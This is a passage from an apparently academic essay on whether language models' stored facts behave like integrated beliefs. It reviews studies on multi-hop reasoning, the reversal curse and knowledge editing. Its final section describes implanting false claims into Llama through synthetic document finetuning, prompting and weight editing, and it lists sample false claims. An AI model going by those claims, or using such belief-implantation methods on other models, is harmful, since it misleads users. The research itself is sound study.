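A model may also score low because it understands the labels differently than intended. Choosing among three labels at random would be right a third of the time, so a model that scores 4% must be systematically choosing a different label. OpenAI's o3 may have done this. It got none of the drug-and-dose questions right, with or without written reasoning, although it passed at least 97% of the matching knowledge checks. When a study has no comparison group, the expected label for the claim that a drug works is "contradiction". But such a study leaves the claim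 unresolved, which is how Jullien and colleagues define "neutral", and they praise one model's "neutral" answer to a question of this kind.

The knowledge check is also too easy. It presents the relevant fact already applied to the patient, so the model only has to recognize correct reasoning. A better check would ask at what level of kidney function metformin becomes unsafe. The experimenters could then state that level in the prompt and repeat the main question. If the model still answered "neutral", unused knowledge would not explain its answer. The study has only ten examples of each type of task, so it is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence of non-integration.

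Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried supplying the facts in *KnowledgeBerg*. Each of their 4,800 multiple-choice questions depends on a complete set, such as the 88 constellations, whose members the model has to sort, count or compare. They also asked models to list the members of each set. How well a model listed a set had almost no relation to whether it answered a question about that set correctly (a correlation of 0.002, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is weak evidence that models fail to use what they know, because even the best model averaged only about 37 out of 100 for the accuracy and completeness of its lists. On most questions, the models would have failed a strict check that they knew the necessary facts.

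Their prompt experiments are more informative. The table shows average accuracy for the open models, with guessing at 10 to 12.5%.

| Prompt | Without the set | With the full set supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 31.9% | 33.9% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% | 46.8% |

With the default prompt, supplying every member of the set added only 2 points, so missing or unused facts can't explain most of the errors. The models couldn't do the sorting and counting even when the prompt listed the set. With step-by-step reasoning, the same information added almost 13 points. A control that supplies the facts in the prompt therefore has to use the same answering method as the test, or it may give the wrong estimate of how well the model would score if it used all the facts.

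Zhang, Meng and colleagues also read 100 wrong answers from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had reasoned in writing. They attributed 42 to missing knowledge, 38 to mistakes in applying it, and 17 to not recognizing what knowledge the question called for. Cases where a known fact went unused would probably fall mostly in the last group, which is much smaller than raw accuracy would suggest.

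In *KLEAR*, the newest study of this kind, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) keep the required knowledge fixed and vary how hard it is to apply. They started from existing Korean exam questions and generated 287 new ones that rely on the same rules. In the easier questions, the model has to judge whether a case meets the condition of a single rule, and in the harder ones it has to decide which of several competing rules applies. With the relevant knowledge in the prompt, seven of the eight models got at least 83% of the easier questions right, but accuracy on the harder ones ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. When the models were also told how the rules relate to one another, accuracy on the harder questions rose by 3 to 15 percentage points.

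The strongest models had less trouble. On a small matched set, with no knowledge supplied, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both levels, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7%. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model got wrong, so these scores would probably be higher on ordinary questions. They also used a model to sort the errors of three Korean models into failures of knowledge and failures of application. An error counted as a failure of knowledge if the model never mentioned the relevant rule, even though the model might have stated the rule correctly if asked.

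## Can models combine facts they learned separately?

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans guarded against shortcuts by inventing 693 couples and a birthplace for one member of each. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts about each couple, always in separate documents and in 30 different wordings. They then asked the models questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

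The training texts also included examples of how to answer such questions. For 450 of the trios, they gave the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning. The experimenters kept the other 243 trios for the test, so the models had seen only the single facts for those.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to answer directly, they scored no better than chance.

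A model can score low despite partial success, because it may give the right city a higher probability without making it the most likely answer. For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the experimenters compared the probability of the right city with that of a city picked at random from the other answers. The two probabilities stayed almost equal throughout training, so the models' outputs showed no progress toward the answer.

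The premise check used the same single-fact questions as the training texts, so a memorized reply would have passed. But the models' success with written reasoning makes this less of a worry, since they had to produce both facts while answering a question they had never seen.

### The same kind of fact, learned differently

When the experimenters put the two facts about each trio in the same training document, Llama answered some of the test questions directly. But when facts about ten other trios separated the two relevant sentences in the document, accuracy fell back to chance, although the right city was still somewhat more likely than a random one. Llama also answered some questions without finetuning when the prompt contained both facts along with ten other trios.

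When the facts appear in the same document, a model may answer correctly without inference. The experimenters point out that if "Showing" regularly comes after "Russ" in a document, training can link the two names directly. Invented facts were supposed to rule out this kind of shortcut.

An experiment that mixed new facts with ones Llama had already learned is more convincing. The experimenters finetuned Llama on sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things. One such fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that required combining a new fact with an old one, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out intermediate steps. No text had linked Nadia to Scala's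 creator, Martin Odersky, so Llama must have combined the facts inside the network at least some of the time.

This pattern matters for Stich's criterion because the facts are of the same kind and the models recall them about equally well, yet what Llama can infer from Russ's marriage seems to depend on where Hay's birthplace appeared in its training data. Stich's student also stored a rule she could not reason from. She had to learn it again from a textbook, whereas these models only need to be allowed to write a sentence first. In that respect they are more like Egan's friend on the stairs, if written reasoning counts as the models' own inference.

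The mixed experiment also suggests that whether a model can use a fact in inference may depend on which other fact it has to combine it with. Llama combined the fact about Nadia with things it had learned in its original training, but it did not combine facts from finetuning with one another. A state like that would not be isolated, but it would not combine with "almost any" other belief either. It would fit better with Marley-Payne's view that beliefs form separate clusters, each integrated internally. The comparison is not exact, since the two experiments used different facts and different amounts of training. However, the experimenters checked the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of rewordings, and none of these explained the difference.

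### Does the order of the layers explain the failure?

A network processes text through its layers in a fixed order, and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. To answer the question about Russ's spouse directly, it has to retrieve "Hay" in one layer and then use "Hay" to retrieve "Showing" in a later one. If Hay's birthplace is stored only in early layers, the model retrieves "Hay" too late to look it up.

Eden Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024. They found that models often identified the bridge entity internally but didn't use it in later layers, and that feeding the state from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct some answers. Fu, Guo and colleagues call the problem depth-local storage in *DiscoLoop* (2026).

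Layer order can't be the whole explanation for the invented couples. If training spread the facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and the models should have answered about half the questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* also tested this directly by training only the early layers, up to layer 12, on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but Llama still scored at chance. In another attempt, the experimenters rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do so for the trios it had practiced on, but not for the test trios.

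Another way to remove the ordering problem is to use a looped transformer, which sends the text through the same layers twice so that every stored fact is available on both passes. Fu and colleagues trained a small one on invented facts about two separate groups of 500 entities. The training included two-hop questions about the first group but only single facts about the second. The network correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group but only 8.3% of those about the second.

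After the first pass, the network gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups, and it could recall every individual fact in one pass. The problem was the form in which the second pass received the bridge entity. A network starts processing any word from a fixed list of numbers, called the word's embedding, and the state left by the first pass only weakly resembled the right entity's embedding. When Fu and colleagues mixed the two in about equal parts, without further training, accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both groups.

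This is strong evidence about small looped networks, because changing a single internal state repaired the failure. It also supports a guess from the experiment on couples. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to output "Hay", but the experimenters suspected that a state suited to producing a name may be poorly suited to looking something up under that name. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model reads the name back as an ordinary word.

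### A word to say and an entity to reason about

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a similar idea on ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Shi taught a model a new fact about a real person, for example that she is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked it for the head of state of her country. After plain finetuning, the models answering directly got about 30% of 213 such questions correct, compared with a little over 50% on the same questions about the original facts. Many of the wrong answers were the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan", the same mistake as giving "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

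Shi measured what the model had in place of the bridge entity. Let *h* be the model's internal state at the end of the words that describe the woman's country, and let *e* be its state, at the same layer, just after it reads "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The distance between them is

distance = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²,

where 0 means that the model represents the description exactly as it represents the name. In Qwen2.5, at the layer where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge entity, the median distance was 0.70 before finetuning and 0.79 after it. The model had learned to say "Japan", but the description of the woman's country had not come to resemble Japan internally.

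Replacing *h* with *e* in a middle layer, with no other change, raised Qwen's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second lookup worked and only lacked the right input. Shi then added a training term that penalizes this distance, which reduced it to 0.16 and raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 71%. On the mixed facts about fictional people and real things, the same method raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing.

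Shi's most striking result for the question of belief came from retraining Qwen on facts it already knew. Retraining on one of the two facts with the added term gave the model no new information, but raised its accuracy on two-hop questions from 75% to 89%. Plain finetuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. The way training stored these facts therefore affected how readily the model could use them in inference, which a recall test would have missed because the model could state them all along.

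### Does the second fact need practice?

Shi attributes the failure to how a model stores the first fact, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the second. They trained a small model on individual facts about made-up symbols, and also on combined questions that used 95% of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second step in another question. If that fact had only appeared alone, the model failed no matter how long it was trained.

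Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers are trained to do. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they were never trained to do for a fact that appeared only on its own. In support of this, they found that a linear formula could predict the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single-fact questions, but much less well for two-hop ones.

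Training the upper layers further on the neglected facts fixed much of the failure, and so did looping. With looping, accuracy reached 84% even when neither fact had appeared in a combined question. Fu and colleagues' looped network reached only 8.3%, probably because it was trained on fewer combined questions per fact. It saw two for every fact that could appear in them, while Zhang and colleagues' model saw about seven.

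The two accounts are compatible. Shi's questions relied on well-known second facts, such as who leads Japan, which probably appear in many kinds of sentence in a model's training data. In the first experiment, both facts about each couple were invented, so both problems may have occurred together. That would also explain why models succeeded when the second fact came from the original training.

Practice at combining facts seems to help only with the particular things practiced. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports results for small models trained on biographies of invented people, some of whom also appeared in sentences that combined two facts. After the best version of this training, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the people in those sentences. It correctly answered about 1% of those about people who had appeared only in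 plain biographies, even in a version where it recalled 97% of the single facts about them. The model may have remembered some of the combined statements from its training text, so its success is weaker evidence that it can make inferences than its failure is that it doesn't combine facts it learned separately.

A model can also lose the ability to combine facts while still knowing them. Fu and colleagues trained their network to predict only the answer to each question, but developers train language models to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two methods using looped networks designed to pass the bridge entity on as an ordinary embedding. When trained only on answers, one design ended with 96 to 100% accuracy on entities it had never seen in a combined question. When the same design was trained on every token, its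 accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%.

Throughout the decline, the network still recalled the single facts and usually found the right bridge entity. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised the final accuracy by at most 18 points, so most of the decline came from the second lookup. The decline remained when Zhang and Chen removed two possible causes, random variation in which word came next and accidental word frequencies in the training set. In one version of the training, it disappeared when they stopped training the network to predict the words before the answer in two-hop sentences, but they don't know why those predictions do harm. They used a single sentence pattern and very small networks, so nobody yet knows whether the decline also happens in full-sized language models.

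### Stronger models and longer chains

These experiments mostly used small models or newly taught facts. Results are better for strong models answering from their original training, and have improved quickly. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues usually found signs of the first lookup inside a model but much less evidence of the second. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published tests of newer models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The questions combine familiar facts in odd ways, so a model is unlikely to have read the answers anywhere. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

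| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. For Claude and Gemini, the prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer, which add no relevant facts but allow extra computation. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and Claude scored 17%.

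Gemini's score is a little less certain than Claude's because users can't turn off Gemini's written reasoning. The test suppressed it by supplying the start of Gemini's reply, and counted any response that still included reasoning as wrong. Redwood Research put the chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the score at a bit less than 10%. Missing facts are unlikely to explain many of the errors, at least for one closely related model, Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing, but it did worse than Opus 4 when answering directly.

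In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared facts in the weights with facts in the prompt more systematically. They built chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and tested each model only on chains in which it knew every fact. For the prompt condition, they gave the entities invented names and mixed in 16 other chains, so that a model could not answer from memory. The table shows the range for three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning turned off.

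| Facts to combine | From memory | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 37–64% | 100% |
| Six | 2–6% | 4–29% |

On questions that required two facts, the models never failed when the facts were in the prompt, but missed between a third and two thirds when they had to rely on memory. The integration score from the previous section would therefore be at most 0.37 to 0.64, depending on the model. Detkov and colleagues excluded chains in which Wikidata, a public database of facts, links the first entity directly to the answer. They did not search the training texts for such links, so some correct answers may still have come from shortcuts.

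The models did poorly with six facts in both conditions, but failing to combine six known facts is much weaker evidence of non-integration than failing to combine two. Stich's criterion concerns how many different beliefs a belief can combine with, not how many steps a thinker can take at once. Few people could work through six steps in their head without pausing, and we would not conclude that they don't believe the six facts.

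Memory also helped when the facts were in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues listed the same facts there under their real names, accuracy on chains of six rose to between 36% and 71%, though the models could barely solve such chains from memory alone. Either the models' stored facts helped them make the inference once the prompt had supplied the links, or the real names made guessing easier.

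OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains of facts than earlier models. One informal test in 2026 asked which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. The inventor is Tesla, whose surname has five letters, so the answer is boron. Without writing any reasoning, Astra answered correctly all 20 times, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. When the question also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

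The test had only 24 questions and did not check each fact separately. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so lucky guesses are possible, but Sol's scores suggest that guessing seldom worked. Astra reportedly runs text through some of its layers more than once, the remedy that helped in small models. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general ability, and nobody outside the company has separated the two explanations.

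### How often do people combine separate facts?

The psychologist Patricia Bauer has studied the same ability in people and calls it "self-derivation through memory integration". In a typical experiment, a child hears in one story that dolphins live in groups called pods, and in another that dolphins talk by clicking and squeaking. Later the experimenter asks how pods talk. Neither story contains the answer, so the child has to connect the two facts through dolphins, the bridge entity. Six-year-olds produced the answer about two thirds of the time. Four-year-olds seldom did, although they could often pick it out from a few choices. Some children remembered both original facts when asked, but still did not combine them.

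Given these rates, it is hard to insist that a belief must combine reliably with every other relevant belief. A four-year-old who says that dolphins live in pods but can't say how pods talk surely still believes something about dolphins. If we compare only the rates, the strongest models fall within the range of young children.

The children had an advantage in this comparison because they could think for as long as they liked before speaking. Models also do much better when they can reason in writing, even on the invented couples. But the four-year-olds' success with a list of choices suggests that the two facts were somehow connected in their minds. Llama and Qwen also chose from a list when asked about the couples, because the experimenters allowed only cities that were answers in the test. Their list was far longer than a child's, but the models assigned the right city no higher probability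 than any other.

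## Why can a model learn that A is B and fail to answer that B is A?

Language models can miss a conclusion even when it follows from a single fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. In one set, the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, each written in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly after finetuning.

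| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. On reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried models of several sizes, more facts, and extra facts stated in both orders, which might teach the model that such sentences can be reversed, but none of this helped. When the prompt contained the fact, however, GPT-3 reversed it almost every time.

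GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son is. This comparison is less conclusive because outsiders don't know the order in which these facts appeared in GPT-4's training text.

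### Recent models

For well-documented facts, the gap is now much smaller. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded when the question followed the article's order, and 74% when the question reversed it. Thinking reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. Of the 13 models they tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on reversed questions.

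Gemini 2.5 Flash can't reverse everything it learns, though. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) finetuned it on the invented celebrities, and it failed completely on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each. They had also trained it to produce the invented names at random, so unfamiliarity with writing them doesn't explain the failure. The most likely reason the gap is smaller for Wikipedia facts is that many texts mention these facts, some in one order and some in the other.

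Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to reason in writing first, and it got some of the reversed questions right by checking candidates. When asked for the free diver who swam with the Kraken, it named one invented celebrity after another, recalled what each had done, and compared this with the question. Each comparison used a fact in the direction the model had learned it. The method works only if the model comes up with the right name, and the model often made mistakes in checking, so it scored well below what it did when the facts were in its prompt.

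### What training in one direction leaves out

Training on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" adjusts a network's weights to make "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband is". A question about Bob's wife requires the network to predict "Alice" from "Bob". The sentence gives no practice at this, because the network predicts "Alice" before it has read "Bob". In principle, the same adjustment could have added something about Alice to the network's representation of Bob. Berglund and colleagues call the adjustment "myopic" because it depends only on how well the network predicts Bob from Alice.

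Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that in a simplified, one-layer network this leaves nothing stored for the reverse question. All the network's knowledge is in a grid of numbers, *W*. If a question concerns a person *s* and a relation *r*, the score of a possible answer *y* is

score(*y*) = ½ *W*(*y*, *s*) + ½ *W*(*y*, *r*),

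where *W*(*y*, *s*) is how strongly the name *s* favors the answer *y*. Suppose the training text says that Alice's husband is Bob and that Carol's husband is Dan. Training raises *W*(Bob, Alice) and *W*(Dan, Carol). To say who Bob's wife is, the network would need *W*(Alice, Bob) to be greater than *W*(Carol, Bob). But no training question was about Bob, so these two numbers end up equal. The relation "wife" favors Alice and Carol equally too, so the network has no reason to prefer either.

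The proposed remedy is to add sentences, called an identity bridge, that lead from each name back to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences change which grid the training settles on, even though they carry no information about who married whom. Of the grids that fit the training data, training tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be smaller for simple, repetitive patterns. The grid for a single couple shows the effect, if we suppose for simplicity that training sets three of its entries to 1.

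| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 (identity bridge) | *x* (never trained) |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 (the marriage) | 1 (identity bridge) |

The nuclear norm of this grid is about 2.24 when *x* is 0 and 2 when *x* is 1, so training fills in the entry that the reverse question needs. Without the bridge, the two bridge entries would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* is 0.

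The remedy works less well in a real language model. Ma and colleagues finetuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on facts about 100 invented couples. With the remedy, it answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all, so they used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. Some errors came from a shortcut in which the model repeated the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long.

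### One stored fact or two?

Other remedies directly train the network to predict A from B. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used every training text twice, once as written and once in reverse with the names kept intact. Another method hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the network to restore them, so it sometimes has to recover "Alice" from the rest of the sentence about Bob.

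Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what this second kind of training changes inside a model. Models trained with two versions of it answered 86.4% and 45.0% of the reversed questions about the invented celebrities correctly, while models trained the ordinary way answered almost none. When the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%.

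Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states when answering a forward question and its reverse. If a model stored one fact and used it in both directions, these two states should be more alike than the states for two unrelated facts, but they found little sign of this. They also looked for a consistent difference between the states for a fact and its reverse, which could reflect a general operation for reversing facts. A simple classifier could not distinguish this difference from the difference between a fact and some other fact. They concluded that the models had probably learned each fact and its reverse as two separate entries. This evidence is suggestive, but the models were small and the classifier could detect only linear patterns.

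Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden words in any order, suffer much less from the reversal curse. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) show that training a one-layer version to complete "\_\_\_ is B" also helps it complete "B is \_\_\_", because the model uses the same number for how strongly B suggests A wherever B stands in the sentence. But in both tasks the model predicts A from B. It uses a different number to predict B from A, so it still has to store a fact twice to recall it in both directions.

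It may be hard for a network to store such a fact only once. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) suggests that a network represents Bob one way when it reads his name and another way when it is about to produce it, and does not learn that the two represent the same person. This resembles Shi's finding that a model could say "Japan" without representing a woman's country as Japan. When Wang and Sun gave every entity a single symbol and trained a standard network on many facts in both directions, it learned to reverse facts it had seen in only one direction. Standard networks apparently don't learn to do this when they have to work with ordinary names.

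If a model stores the two directions separately, it can pass a behavioral test of integration without having any single state that plays the role of a belief. Suppose a model names Bob when asked for Alice's husband, and Alice when asked for Bob's wife. It may have one state that leads only from Alice to Bob and another that leads only from Bob to Alice, each nearly as isolated as a stored rule of grammar, even though we would naturally explain both answers by one belief about who is married to whom. This difference matters under Stich's criterion, which applies to single states. A dispositionalist can ignore it because the model's answers are the same either way.

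One test is to change a model's answer to the forward question and check whether its answer to the reversed question also changes. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the reversed answer can stay the same.

### Unused knowledge or failed recall?

The reversal curse looks like the simplest kind of non-integration, because the model needs to retrieve only one fact. If Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. For invented celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, GPT-3 passed the premise check 96.7% of the time and the in-prompt control almost every time, but it hardly ever drew the conclusion from its weights.

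Calderon and colleagues instead argue that models have the reverse association but fail to recall it. They reason that a model without it would struggle with reversed questions in any format. But in multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They compare this to a person who can't recall a name but feels sure of recognizing it.

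This argument is incomplete because multiple choice lets a model work forward from the options. If "Uriah Hawthorne" is one of them, the model can recall what Hawthorne did and compare it with the question. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found good evidence that models do this. They finetuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and asked them to match descriptions to names.

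| Order in training | Producing the name | Choosing it from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the second row, the models could usually produce the name but did no better than chance at picking it from a set of options. Apparently the options led them to try to recall facts starting from the names, and in training no information about these people had followed their names. When Lin and colleagues had the models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name.

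So success in multiple choice is weak evidence that a model has stored the reverse association. But it does suggest a modest kind of integration, in which a fact learned in one direction can help answer a question asked in the other. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) uses this to train a model. A teacher model looks for a parent's child by checking which candidate best predicts the parent's name, and a second model trains on the teacher's answers. Without such answers to train on, the second model got fewer than 3% of the questions right.

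The better reading probably depends on the fact. If a model has seen a fact in only one order, it has no reverse association to recall and would have to infer the answer, so its failure is non-integration. A well-known fact has probably appeared in both orders, so a model that misses the reversed question may have stored the answer but failed to retrieve it.

People also recall material less well backward than forward, according to several studies that Berglund and colleagues cite. They note that we recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse, and cite research in which other primates often failed to apply what they had learned in one order to the reverse order. But the alphabet is a memorized sequence, not a fact about who someone is, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models.

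Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H but can't say who lives in 23-H, much as GPT-4 had trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A list of names would probably help him, as it helped Lin and colleagues' models. But Jack fails with one neighbor on one occasion, and we expect him to remember her name later, whereas the finetuned GPT-3 failed on practically every celebrity, in every wording.

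## When a new fact is put into a model, do its other answers change to fit?

Nobody knows exactly which texts taught a model that Moscow is the capital of Russia, and some of them may also have stated the conclusions the model seems to draw from that fact. Experimenters have more control when they teach a model something false. If a model is taught that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, hardly anything in its original training supports the consequences, so an answer that fits the higher temperature almost certainly comes from the false claim.

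This is also a harder test than the one with Russ and Hay. The models had no information about those couples beforehand, but any model trained on recipes already has an answer about cakes. To pass, it has to use the new temperature wherever the old one mattered. A model that gives 450°F when asked but still writes recipes for 350°F has learned little more than how to repeat the new fact.

Knowledge editing is any method of changing what a model takes to be true about a particular matter. In 2021, Peter Hase and co-authors asked whether editing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it. They concluded that the models they tested had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

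Two more demanding sets of tests appeared in 2023. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and co-authors, checks whether facts closely related to the edited one change too. If an edit gives an actor a new son, for example, the son should also gain the actor's other children as siblings. MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and co-authors, uses questions that combine an edited fact with others. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. In both tests, models that had taken in the new fact often failed to change the answers that depended on it.

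### Three ways to implant a fact

These tests mostly check consequences that are one or two logical steps from a fact. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for much more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false claims, grouped into four levels of plausibility, one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
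|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

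The claim about cakes is also one of the egregious ones. For each claim, the experimenters had a narrative of several paragraphs describing a world where it was true, with background, supporting reasons and possible implications. They then tried three methods of getting the model to accept the claim.

The simplest method was prompting. Another model, Anthropic's Claude, wrote 20 sets of persuasive instructions for the tested model to read before a conversation, and the experimenters used the set that worked best.

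They also edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit. It looks for the layer that holds an existing association, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F, and changes that layer's weights so that the same subject leads to 450°F, while limiting the change to avoid disturbing other facts. Since AlphaEdit can only replace one short phrase with another, they had to break each narrative into many single-sentence edits.

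The most laborious method was synthetic document finetuning, which teaches a model a claim by training it on many generated documents that take the claim for granted. For each claim, a model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, averaging about 500 tokens each. The experimenters finetuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Belief depth

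Slocum and colleagues use *belief depth* to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. It has three parts. *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. *Robustness* is whether the model sticks to the fact when it examines its own answers or someone argues against them. The third part is whether the model's internal activity represents the fact in the same way as things it learned in ordinary training.

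Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways. In downstream tasks, the model had to do a job in which the fact mattered, such as writing software for a smart oven. To test causal implications, they gave it questions that didn't mention the fact but concerned something the fact would affect, such as temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries. The model also had to make Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from plausible assumptions, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner, so a model that has absorbed the new temperature should allow for this.

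A judge model then classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth. Prompted and finetuned models used most of the implanted facts in all three kinds of test, although both did worse on the egregious claims, especially in downstream tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely used the implanted facts. The false law of gravity even changed a finetuned model's estimate of how likely we are to find planets around other stars. Finetuned models also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the synthetic documents were in English.

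The scores for events after the end of the training data are less impressive than they look, because even the unedited model tended to favor the false version. It did so because the real events were often surprising, while the false version described nothing surprising.

To test robustness, the experimenters told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, they showed it a passage supporting the claim and asked what was wrong with the passage. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

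Prompted models often abandoned the false claim when challenged. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, and a model prompted to say that it had passed at first did so. After reading the warning about false finetuning, the model answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The finetuned model read the same warning and repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the experimenters asked it to find the error in this account, it questioned only a detail about a six-week abortion ban. Letting a finetuned model reason in writing for up to 1,200 tokens did not reliably weaken implanted facts either.

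The egregious claims were the main exception. A model finetuned on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the experimenters showed it a text stating this law and asked it to criticize the text, it identified the law as false.

### Integration and firmness

Stich's criterion is about how widely a state can combine with other beliefs, so only the generality tests are directly relevant to it. Robustness is closer to firmness of belief, and in people a belief often has one of these properties without the other. Someone who half believes a rumor about layoffs may cancel a vacation and start looking for work because of it, then drop the belief at the first official denial.

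The results with prompted facts show that Stich's criterion, integration, doesn't distinguish beliefs from suppositions. While a person supposes something, it combines with their beliefs about as freely as a real belief would. The prompted models behaved in much the same way. They relied on a false fact in code, advice and estimates, then abandoned it when asked what was really true. Integration may work well for Stich's purpose, which was to distinguish beliefs from states like a stored rule of grammar, but a test of robustness is useful for distinguishing them from suppositions.

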